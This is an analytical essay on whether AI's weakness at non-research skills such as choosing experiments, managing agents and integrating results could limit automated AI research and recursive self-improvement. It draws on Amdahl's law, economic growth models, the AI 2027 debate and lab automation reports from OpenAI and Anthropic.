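# Which non-research skills could limit automated AI research and recursive self-improvement

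## The explosion argument and the work that AI research consists of

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems design and build their successors with little or no human work. It could cause an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI progress keeps accelerating because AI does the research that improves AI. No company has announced full RSI, but the leading AI companies already give much of their research work to agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster.

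AI agents are strongest at writing code and running experiments that someone else has specified. A research programme also needs someone to choose the experiments, manage the workers who carry them out, combine the results in one model and keep the effort on course for months. These are non-research skills, meaning those used to run a research programme rather than to solve a set problem. Does the argument for an intelligence explosion still hold if AI excels at coding but is weak at these skills?

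### Good's argument and its modern form

The mathematician I. J. Good made the explosion argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts from the passage in which he defines such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all those that came after the first, and he thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

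Good's definition of ultraintelligence requires a machine to beat everyone at "all" intellectual activities, which include picking projects and running a laboratory, so he never had to ask what happens if the machine is brilliant at some of the work and poor at the rest. He did see that people and machines had different strengths. *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, on organism.earth, includes a line in which he credits the machine with speed and accuracy in routine calculation, and man with imagination. His definition of ultraintelligence assumes that this difference has gone.

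Present-day versions of the argument start from systems that exist, or nearly exist, and can't define the problem away. Stripped down, they have three premises:

1. AI can do AI research.
2. More research labour yields better AI.
3. Better AI does more research, and does it better.

If all three hold, a first system can create a second, which can create a third, each better at research than the one before. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the classic case as a feedback loop in which AI designs better software, which makes AI more capable of designing better software.

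Critics doubt most parts of this argument. Good ideas may get harder to find, so that extra research labour yields less and less. *An AI skeptic's case for recursive self-improvement*, a 2026 forum post, treats the early steps as near certain but questions the last one. It argues that AI may well speed up AI research, but that nobody knows how far or how fast the process will go.

Uneven skills cause trouble at an earlier step in the argument, the premise that AI can do AI research. That premise combines two claims. The first is that AI can do the tasks that make up AI research, and the evidence for this is strong and getting stronger. The second is that doing those tasks amounts to doing the whole job, which weak non-research skills would undermine.

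Two experiments from 2026 suggest how widely the claims can differ. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the first, in which agents running on the company's Claude models worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, over 800 cumulative hours and with about $18,000 of computing, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size the company sells.

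In the second experiment, agents had no score to improve. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study that used research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents tackled the questions without seeing the papers, and the researchers who had written the papers graded the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they were bad at settling on hypotheses, deciding what evidence would answer the question, and noticing when an approach had failed and they needed to start over. The two studies differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the missing score is a plausible cause of these weaknesses, since an agent with a score to raise doesn't have to work out for itself whether it is making progress.

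OpenAI's stated goals follow the same division. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines an automated "research intern" as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had one. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher, which it aims to have by March 2028. For now, people at OpenAI set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

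### Jaggedness

This unevenness is usually called jaggedness. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, recalls in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that he and his co-authors coined the phrase "jagged frontier" in 2023. It describes how AI does some work very well and other work very badly, in a pattern that doesn't match human intuitions about what is hard. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in much the same sense, for a model that performs at expert level on many challenging tasks but fails at others that most people find simple.

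A skill could hold research back if the work requires it and AI remains worse at it than the people it would replace. Jaggedness alone is not enough, because a system could be far better at mathematics than at management and still manage better than any person. Mollick discusses a version of this point by Tomas Pueyo, who pictures the whole frontier of AI ability growing outward until even its weakest parts lie beyond the human range.

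A small gap in an AI system's abilities can be enough to keep a human involved. Mollick's example is a study in which researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce twelve Cochrane reviews, which are very thorough surveys of medical evidence. By the researchers' estimate, the system did about twelve work-years of reviewing in two days, and it was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or email trial investigators to ask for unpublished data. These gaps accounted for less than 1% of the errors, but they meant the work still needed a person who knew how such reviews are made.

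It is hard to say how long any particular gap will last. Helen Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, argues that we should expect AI capabilities to stay extremely uneven. Mollick also expects the unevenness to persist, but points out that companies work on whatever is holding their systems back, as they did with mathematics, and that a weakness that has lasted for years can then disappear suddenly. A list of the skills AI lacks today is therefore poor evidence of which skills it will lack in two years, though it is better evidence of where companies will focus their effort.

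### One idea's path through a laboratory

To see where the non-research skills come in, it helps to follow a single idea. Suppose that a researcher suspects a model would learn to program better if its training data ran from easy examples to hard ones. (The idea is invented, but the route is the ordinary one.)

An idea starts as one proposal among many. Anthropic says that its employees, working with highly capable models, now produce far more ideas and initiatives than the company can pursue. Testing an idea uses experiment compute, the computing power a laboratory has for trying things out, as opposed to training its final models or serving its users. Someone has to decide which ideas get a share. That calls for research taste, the ability to pick ideas and experiments that turn out to be worth the computing power and time they take.

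The next step is a small test, in which an agent writes the code to sort the data, trains one small model on the sorted version and another on the usual mixture, and compares their scores. Agents excel at this sort of work, and a researcher can run several at once. Managing them is a new job for the researcher, who has to divide up the work, notice when an agent has misunderstood its instructions, and decide which results to believe.

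If the small test looks good, the laboratory tries a larger one, because a gain in a small model may shrink or vanish in a big one. The larger test takes longer, costs more and may need new infrastructure, and someone has to catch the bugs. Weeks later, whoever is in charge has to remember what the test was for, which shortcuts the small version took, and what result would be a reason to stop. Coordination over such long periods depends on being able to learn new things permanently, which language models have lacked. In late 2025, Mollick named this inability as a major source of jaggedness.

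The last stage is merging the sorted data into the core training run, the large and expensive run that produces the company's next main model. The data now has to work with the changes other teams want to make. One team may have changed the mix of data and another the way the model updates itself, and each change may have worked well alone. Integration means deciding which changes can go in together and, if the combined run goes wrong, finding out which one caused the problem.

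OpenAI describes its own research similarly. Its researchers design improvements, write evaluations to judge them, build the infrastructure to test them at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and integrate the successful ones into a core training run. The company writes that capabilities advance when all these steps go right together, and that a failure at any one can constrain the entire loop.

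### A task list for AI research

Until recently nobody outside the companies had a detailed list of what AI researchers do all day. O\*NET, the database that economists use to study automation in the United States, covers about 1,000 occupations, but its entry for computer research scientists begins with analysing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could mean nearly anything. The research group Epoch AI tried to do better in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) splits the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks under six phases:

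- Decide: what to work on, what to continue, where to put resources
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications
- Build: code and datasets
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users
- Analyze: experiments, models, deployment, outside work
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status, decisions

Epoch AI's staff then gave each task an automation level from 0 to 5.

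| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; people don't use it for the task |
| 1 | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises and approves |
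| 5 | Does the task end to end with little or no human involvement |

Monitoring runs, for example, is part of the Run phase and involves watching training and evaluation runs, catching problems as they emerge and fixing them. At level 1, an engineer might ask a chatbot what an error message means. At level 3, an agent might trace the fault and draft a repair while the engineer decides whether to pause the run. At level 5, the AI would do all of this without an engineer.

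Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective, and the list came from a literature review and brainstorming. The list also describes research as people now do it. AI systems might not need to write a memo summarising their findings, for example, if they could share them another way. Even so, the list shows which parts of the job a rising benchmark score applies to and which it doesn't. OpenAI has used the six phases to sort its agents' output, and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share.

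The list covers some non-research skills poorly. Choosing experiments falls mostly under Decide, and some of management falls under Communicate, but integration and long-term coordination have no phase of their own because they are largely a matter of how tasks fit together. A laboratory could therefore reach a high average level across the sixty tasks while people still did most of the work of fitting them together. Epoch AI's staff raise a similar worry about existing benchmarks, since fine-tuning a small model is different from coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success.

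### Why choosing experiments belongs on both sides

Choosing experiments is hard to classify because it takes both research and management skill. Predicting that easy-to-hard ordering will help a large model takes knowledge of how models learn. Deciding whether to give the test a thousand processors this week, when another team wants them too, is a management decision. It requires the scientific prediction as well as knowledge of what else is in the queue and what the company needs next.

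Published breakdowns of AI research differ on where they place deciding which experiments to run. Anthropic counts it as research, not engineering. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, divides the work into levels, ordered roughly by how hard each looks to automate. Engineering is the lowest level, followed by conducting experiments. Proposing experiments belongs to the third level, "ideation", while prioritising among them belongs to the highest, "strategy & leadership", along with setting directions and orchestrating the work.

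Evidence was thinnest for that top rung. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for either of the upper two rungs when they wrote, and they warned that there might be little data on progress there until shortly before full automation.

### Full and partial automation

Toner and colleagues define full automation as AI systems driving the entire research process. RSI in the strict sense requires something close to that, but a speed-up in research doesn't. Epoch AI notes that an intelligence explosion could start well before AI research is fully automated, since AI would probably give researchers substantial uplift by then. Uplift is how many times faster or more productive researchers are with AI than without it.

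Anthropic uses this distinction to answer the objection that choosing problems is the most important part of research. The company argues that breakthrough ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. Even if Claude never acquires good research taste, people could spend most of their time setting directions while Claude did the rest, and Anthropic thinks this would still bring "compounding acceleration".

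The argument supports acceleration well but compounding less well. Once people spend nearly all their time on direction, a better coding agent saves them very little more time. Further gains from automation would have to come from quicker or better direction, which AI can't supply under the argument's own assumptions. Anthropic has already run into a mild form of this problem, because agents now write so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

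The participants in the 2025 workshop disagreed about what happens after that. Some expected faster progress to clear each bottleneck soon after it appeared, until AI research was fully automated. Others thought that the tasks AI has taken over so far are unusually easy to describe and check. If so, success at them is weak evidence that AI can do the remaining tasks. For example, it is easy to check whether code passes a test, but much harder to check whether a laboratory spent its last three months on the right experiments, because nobody ran the alternatives.

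## How one slow step limits the whole process

Suppose AI makes it ten times faster to write code and run experiments but doesn't speed up choosing experiments, managing agents or merging results. The laboratory as a whole will speed up by less than ten times. The overall speedup depends on how much of the work those slower tasks make up, and on whether extra coding can compensate for them.

### Amdahl's law

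The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the simplest version of this argument in 1967. He was thinking of computers that could split part of a program among many processors but had to run the rest one step at a time. If a share p of the work goes k times faster and the rest goes no faster, the whole job goes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

times faster.

Suppose a research project needs 100 days of work, and AI speeds up 70 of those days tenfold but the other 30 not at all. The project now takes 7 + 30 = 37 days, which is about 2.7 times as fast. Even if the sped-up work took no time, the project would still take 30 days, so AI can't make it more than about 3.3 times as fast.

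The slow work took up 30% of the old project but takes up 81% of the new one. Another tenfold gain in coding would only cut the project from 37 days to 30.7, while doubling the speed of the slow work would cut it to 22 days, 4.5 times faster than the original. A fairly modest tool for managing agents would therefore speed up this laboratory more than a coding model ten times better than the one it has.

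The law matters more as the desired speed-up grows. If 1% of the work can't be sped up, the whole process can get at most a hundred times faster. That limit hardly matters to someone who wants research to go twice as fast, but it rules out a thousandfold speed-up.

### Why fixed shares can mislead

The calculation above assumes that every project needs the same mix of work, 70 days of one kind and 30 of another, even if one kind becomes much quicker to do. A real laboratory would change the mix, relying more on execution and less on judgement as execution became quicker. If running an experiment takes almost no staff time, researchers can try twenty variants instead of spending a week deciding which one to try.

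Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that gives output from the amounts of the inputs. A common choice is the constant-elasticity (CES) function:

R = [a·F^ρ + (1 − a)·S^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here R is research output, F is the amount of fast work, S is the amount of slow work, and a is the weight on fast work. The key parameter, σ, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of the other. If coding becomes 1% cheaper relative to management, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use about σ% more coding per unit of management.

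The table below shows the factor by which research output rises as the fast work grows, with the 70/30 weights unchanged and the slow work held fixed.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the fast work | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 5.0 | 25 | No ceiling |
| 2 (easy substitutes) | 6.3 | 53 | No ceiling |

Strict complements are useless without each other. If a person must approve every experiment and is already approving as many as possible, agents that propose more experiments only make the queue longer. In the Cobb-Douglas case, 1% more fast work adds about 0.7% to output, however much of it there already is. If fast and slow work are easy substitutes, enough fast work, such as coding, makes the slow work nearly unnecessary.

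An elasticity of substitution of 0.5 gives exactly the same figures as Amdahl's law. Under Amdahl's law, people can use the time they save on coding to do more of the slow work, so the laboratory does better than it would if the amount of slow work were fixed and the two kinds of work were strict complements.

If the elasticity of substitution between steps is below one, the steps that don't improve put a ceiling on the output of the whole process. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews economic work in which these hard-to-improve steps, or "weak links", hold back growth even when AI automates much of the production of ideas.

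Nobody has a good measurement of the elasticity between, say, coding and choosing experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses 0.61 for the elasticity between research tasks, a value from Epoch AI's economic model of automation, and treats anything from 0 to 0.83 as possible. That range is very wide in its consequences. In Tadepalli's model, staff move to whatever tasks AI can't do, and the most research a laboratory can produce is its all-human output multiplied by

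(human-only share of tasks)^(−1/(1 − σ))

If people still have to do 30% of the tasks, the maximum speedup is 3.3 times when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is zero, as in Amdahl's law, but about 22 times when it is 0.61. If they have to do 10%, the maximums are 10 and about 370 times. Depending on the elasticity, the same gap in AI's skills could therefore be a hard limit on research or go almost unnoticed for years.

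### When progress feeds on itself

Everything so far concerns a single improvement in AI, but in recursive self-improvement the gains feed back into research. Whether that loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly better AI adds research labour compared with how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

Let A stand for the quality of AI software, measured by how much research work it can do on a given set of chips. Let L be the total amount of research labour. A standard growth model has

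growth rate of A ∝ L^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress. It is usually below one because people or agents working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If A doubles while labour stays the same, the growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β.

Now suppose AI does all the research, so that L grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for L gives

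growth rate of A ∝ A^λ · A^(−β) = A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates only when λ is greater than β. If, for example, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 15%, so each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next takes about 10.4 and the one after that 9.1. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years, though physical limits would stop growth sooner. If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, so growth slows even though AI does all the work.

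Full automation is therefore not enough for an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this point against Good's argument.

Next, put people back into part of the process. Suppose research labour is a Cobb-Douglas mix of AI work, with share s, and a fixed amount of human work, H:

L = A^s · H^(1 − s)

The growth rate is now proportional to A^(sλ − β), so growth accelerates only if sλ > β. With the same illustrative numbers, AI's share has to exceed two-thirds. At a share of 0.7, growth barely accelerates, since 0.42 is just above 0.40, and each doubling of A raises the growth rate by only 1.4%. At 0.5, growth slows as A rises. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same form for technological research in general. It gives thinking work a weight of 0.7, based on labour's share of research spending, and physical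 work and equipment the rest.

If human work is a strict complement to AI work, the human staff limit how high L can go, however much AI is added. Once L reaches that limit, it stays constant while A^(−β) keeps falling, so growth slows. With β at 0.4, each doubling of A takes about a third longer than the last. Any elasticity of substitution below one eventually has the same result if people keep a fixed share of the work, but this may take a long time, and progress can accelerate for a while first.

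Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. In their example, an AI system runs two algorithms, and AI research improves only one of them. If both start out using the same amount of compute and AI reduces one to zero, the system's total compute halves and then stops falling. Here Amdahl's law applies to the product instead of the research process. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run more efficiently, and less where checking takes many, such as designing new model architectures. A spurt that comes from easily checked work will stall unless AI also starts to speed up the work that is harder to check. An acceleration this year would therefore be weak evidence of a lasting one.

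When AI's skills are jagged, how bad it is at its worst skill matters less than whether a laboratory can get around the work that needs that skill. If AI never learns to integrate results, and nothing else can replace integration, then the speed at which people integrate results will eventually limit the whole process, however good AI becomes at coding. If extra coding can partly make up for weak integration, the loop can still accelerate, but only if it meets the stricter condition sλ > β.

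That leaves the case in which AI's gaps keep closing. Tadepalli models it by letting the human-only share of tasks shrink as AI improves. Suppose that a 1% improvement in A shrinks the human-only share by μ%, and raises the research labour that AI supplies from a given amount of computing by η%. An explosion then needs both

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

The condition on η is the one derived above for the case η = 1. The condition on μ requires the ceiling to rise fast enough that it doesn't limit progress. If AI only gets more efficient at tasks it can already do, the human tasks increasingly limit the overall speed, as in Amdahl's law. If AI only learns new tasks, the laboratory has to spread the same chips over more kinds of work without gaining any labour. Neither kind of progress can make up for a lack of the other.

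AI never does all the work in this model, because the human-only share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. An explosion can happen anyway. That's a real advance on arguments that start from full automation, such as Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

But Tadepalli optimistically assumes that the human-only share keeps shrinking at a steady rate, so AI never gets stuck on any skill. If AI took over everything except choosing experiments and then made no headway on that, μ would fall to zero and the condition on the ceiling would fail. Tadepalli also assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Deciding whether to stop a failing project can take an afternoon, so it would count as an easy task. When Tadepalli fits the model to data, the supply of AI labour looks more likely than the human-only tasks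 to be the binding limit, but these assumptions make that result weak evidence about non-research skills.

### Is AI 2027 a bet against Amdahl's law?

The best-known argument over these ideas concerns AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates AI research and superintelligence follows within a few years. Its forecast estimates how long people working without AI would need to get from one level of AI to the next, then divides that time by an estimate of how much AI would speed up the work.

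| Level of AI | Assumed speed-up of AI research |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 times |

The forecast depends mostly on the speed-ups. Based on its median figures, people working without AI would need well over a century to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence.

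*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a forum post from the same month, objects that such speed-ups are possible only if AI accelerates nearly every detail of the work. In the comments, its author gives an example. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload, and AI is far better than people at 150 of them, somewhat better at 40, and little or no help with the last 10. Those 10 make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can be at most 100 times faster.

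AI 2027 had anticipated this objection. It considers an AI that is superb at choosing experiments but can't help implement them, in a setting where implementation takes half of researchers' time. By Amdahl's law, the speed-up should stay below two. But if the AI chose much better experiments, researchers would learn more from each one, and progress could more than double even if implementation were no faster.

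They are right that Amdahl's law accounts for time and not quality, but their example reverses which skill AI is likely to master first. As the post points out, choosing good experiments is a relatively advanced skill, which AI will probably acquire well after it learns to implement them. Today's agents are better at implementing experiments than at choosing them. An AI that implements superbly and chooses badly can run more experiments, but they will be worse, and it is much less obvious that the greater number will make up for the lower quality.

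Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a more effective reply. He pointed out that the forecast's levels refer to AI's weakest relevant ability. A "superhuman AI researcher" has to beat human researchers at whatever would otherwise hold up the work, so by definition it has no skill gaps that matter. It would also run about 30 times faster than a person, so even if it only matched people's skill at the 10 awkward activities, the limit in the example would rise from 100 to 3,000.

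*Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* accepts this and withdraws the post's claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after AI reaches each level. It adds that the levels now look harder to reach than before and might take longer.

If a superhuman researcher has no important weaknesses by definition, then the reply is right that jaggedness can't slow down what happens after it arrives. But jaggedness can still delay the arrival. The main question is then whether the forecast is right that people alone would take 3.4 years to turn a superhuman coder into a superhuman researcher. That estimate rests partly on a guess that whatever worked for coding would also work for research "with a bit of extra tinkering". If getting AI to choose experiments or run long projects takes a new idea, 3.4 years could be much too short.

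Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, gave a reason to think the gap is small. A coding task that takes a person months has few intermediate results that anyone can check, and its goals are often vague, so it mostly lacks the automatic checks that make coding look easy to automate. An AI that could do such a task would have learned to plan and to work without clear feedback, so it should be close to having the other skills too. This is a good argument against expecting AI to become superhuman at months-long coding while remaining very bad at everything else. It also implies that the superhuman coder is further off than one would guess from scores on short coding tasks.

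The remaining dispute was over how fast AI is improving at messy work that is hard to check, and which activities AI research includes. The author asked for someone to list all of those activities, and Epoch AI's task list, published a year later, partly does this.

### Experiment compute, a limit that is not a skill

Greenblatt did concede one serious bottleneck, computing power. Even if a lab's AI workers had every skill it needs, it might be unable to go faster, because testing their ideas requires chips. A shortage of compute for experiments is the main alternative to weak skills as an explanation of why automated research might disappoint.

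Agents also use chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote an OpenAI statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If a laboratory's total computing power is fixed, chips used to run agents can't be used for experiments.

The production function also applies with experiment compute in place of slow human work. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) ask when software progress would explode if AI could fully replace human researchers and the stock of chips stayed fixed.

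- If labour and compute are easy substitutes, λ > β is enough.
- In the Cobb-Douglas case, λ multiplied by labour's weight must exceed β.
- If labour and compute are complements, β must be negative, so that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI. The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is therefore crucial, but their estimates of it gave opposite answers, 2.58 under one set of assumptions and about zero under another.

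The two answers differ because the higher one uses raw computing power as the input, while the lower one uses the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning tests close in size to the largest training runs. Computing power has become much cheaper, but the largest models have grown so fast that a near-frontier experiment costs more than it used to. Whether compute is a severe limit therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small, cheap tests.

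In *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?*, Josephson and his team found that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most tend to need the most computing power to discover and confirm. If that holds generally, even a large number of well-designed small experiments can't replace the big ones.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues against a severe limit, but first sets out the economic case for one. One estimate for American manufacturing puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at about 0.7. If AI research had the same elasticity, with equal weights on labour and compute, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only about sixfold. Other economic estimates put the maximum speed-up between 2 and 100 times.

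Forethought considers most of these ceilings implausibly low. The estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. An AI laboratory, unlike a factory, can also improve the input it is short of. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model to a given level, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level.

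A sceptic could object that only near-frontier experiments count, and that better algorithms don't make more of them possible because the frontier moves too. Forethought replies that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed over the past ten years, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips. This is decent evidence against the extreme case, in which no amount of extra labour can make up for a lack of near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence against a moderate limit, because AI companies hired a lot of researchers over the same years, and the extra people may have made up for the missing experiments.

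Forethought's best guess is an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. That would put the ceiling at at least thirty times today's pace. Compute would hardly limit progress until AI labour had grown very large, so it could stop an explosion late on but probably wouldn't prevent it from starting. The guess depends heavily on the author's sense of what abundant AI researchers could achieve, and Forethought labels the piece a rough research note.

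Even when compute limits research only mildly, a large gain in labour produces a much smaller gain in progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the Cobb-Douglas case with equal weights on labour and experiment compute. Output in that case rises with the square root of labour, so doubling the pace of software progress takes about a fourfold uplift for researchers, and tripling it takes about a ninefold one. The uplift also has to keep growing to hold the new pace, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

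Better research taste can partly make up for a shortage of chips, because a laboratory that chooses better experiments wastes less computing on bad ideas.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies of every employee joined their company, each thinking 30 times faster than a person, for 900 times as much thinking in total. Computing power for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate. The researchers estimated that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed how unsure they were. Most of them named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint. With equal weights on labour and compute, Cotra's square-root rule would turn 900 times the labour into 30 times the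 pace, so even the highest estimate, 20 times, implies a tighter limit.

They disagreed about how much choosing better experiments would help. One thought that people were already good at choosing, and that noise in the results limits how good anyone can get. Another suggested that a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case AI copies that picked more of those few could make a large difference.

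The range is a guess about a hypothetical company, made by five people from the interviewers' own networks before today's coding agents existed. The hypothetical company had no jaggedness, because every AI copy had the same skills as the person it was copied from. One of the five called that highly unlikely and expected real AI workers to be much better than people at some things and worse at others.

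## How much of the research cycle AI does now

In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight AI researchers which parts of their work AI might take over. All eight expected automation over the next five years to come mainly in engineering, such as writing and debugging code, but they disagreed about the pace. Two expected agents to run experiments from plain-language descriptions within five years, which could free up half or more of the researchers' working hours. Two others expected only a modest effect on research, and one researcher called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit.

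They were right that engineering would come first, and the two optimists were closest on how quickly it would happen. By mid-2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment.

In the interviews, researchers described planning and forming hypotheses as vital but quick, and engineering as just as important but much slower. So an AI company that publishes an automation figure based on hours, lines of code or amount of text is mostly measuring engineering. That figure could get close to 100% while people still made every decision about what to work on.

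### OpenAI's agent logs

In September and November 2026, OpenAI published reports on its own use of agents. For the September report, it used logs from its research organisation to sort the agents' output by Epoch AI's six phases. It measured the output in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model writes one at a time.

In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure, which belongs to the Build phase. By August, agents were producing more in every category, with notable growth in technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the total.

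The growth in technical help from AI has changed how people at OpenAI work. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also fell in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions have gone. This is some of the best evidence in the report because it suggests that researchers no longer need help they used to ask for, whereas a count of tokens can't show whether the text was useful.

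OpenAI's figures for total use are harder to interpret. The median researcher used agents modestly at the start of the year, but by mid-August was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. The heaviest-using tenth were using more than $7,000 a day. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives a figure of up to $23,000 a day by the time of the November report.

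Until June, agents ran for less time in total than people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. But runtime doesn't show how much useful work agents did, because eight hours spent on a hopeless repair count as much as eight hours spent finding the fault. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had much more computing power than in 2025, which could explain some of the increase.

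OpenAI had another AI system classify whether the agents' work succeeded. The company grouped tasks by how long a person would probably have needed and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, though people often had to step in on the longer tasks.

The November report has a stricter headline measure, the share of tasks that agents complete without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that this share was 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. In the September report, a task could count as a success even if someone had intervened, so the two reports' figures shouldn't be read as a single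 trend.

OpenAI also widened the November report to cover where researchers spend their time and how useful they find AI. Agent logs alone can't show either, and both help identify the work that people still do themselves.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. The index is meant to cover all of this work, whether or not agents were involved. It uses Epoch AI's automation levels, in which AI "collaborates" at level 3, "leads" at level 4 and is autonomous at level 5.

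An article from a Chinese technology news outlet, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), sets out the method:

1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed.
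4. A separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

Anthropic weighted the results by human working time, so work that takes up more hours counts for more. The last two rows of the table follow from Anthropic's statement that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above.

| Automation level | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| 5 (autonomous) | None |
| 4 (leads) | About 26% |
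| 3 (collaborates) | Between 64% and 74% |
| 0 to 2 | Under 10% |

In February, Claude had led less than 1% of the work. The rise is large, but some of it may come from where the line between levels is drawn. Suppose that in February Claude wrote most of the code for some kind of task and an engineer put the pieces together. A modest improvement could move that task from level 3 to level 4, which would add as much to the 26% as a task that Claude had done no part of before.

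The level 3 row is more informative about non-research skills than the 26% figure, because at that level a person still makes the decisions and combines the parts. Anthropic's staff therefore did both for about two-thirds of the work, measured by time.

The headline figures don't show which kinds of work make up the lowest-scoring tenth. Direction-setting is an obvious candidate. Anthropic has described it as a single-digit percentage of the work, so the company could report more than 90% at level 3 or above even if direction-setting were not automated at all.

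### From writing code to choosing problems

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the work that the company's staff still do, using data up to May 2026. Automation had gone furthest in the Build phase. Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

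Claude also does some of the code review, reading proposed changes before they are merged. Anthropic estimates that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website, leaving the rest for people to catch.
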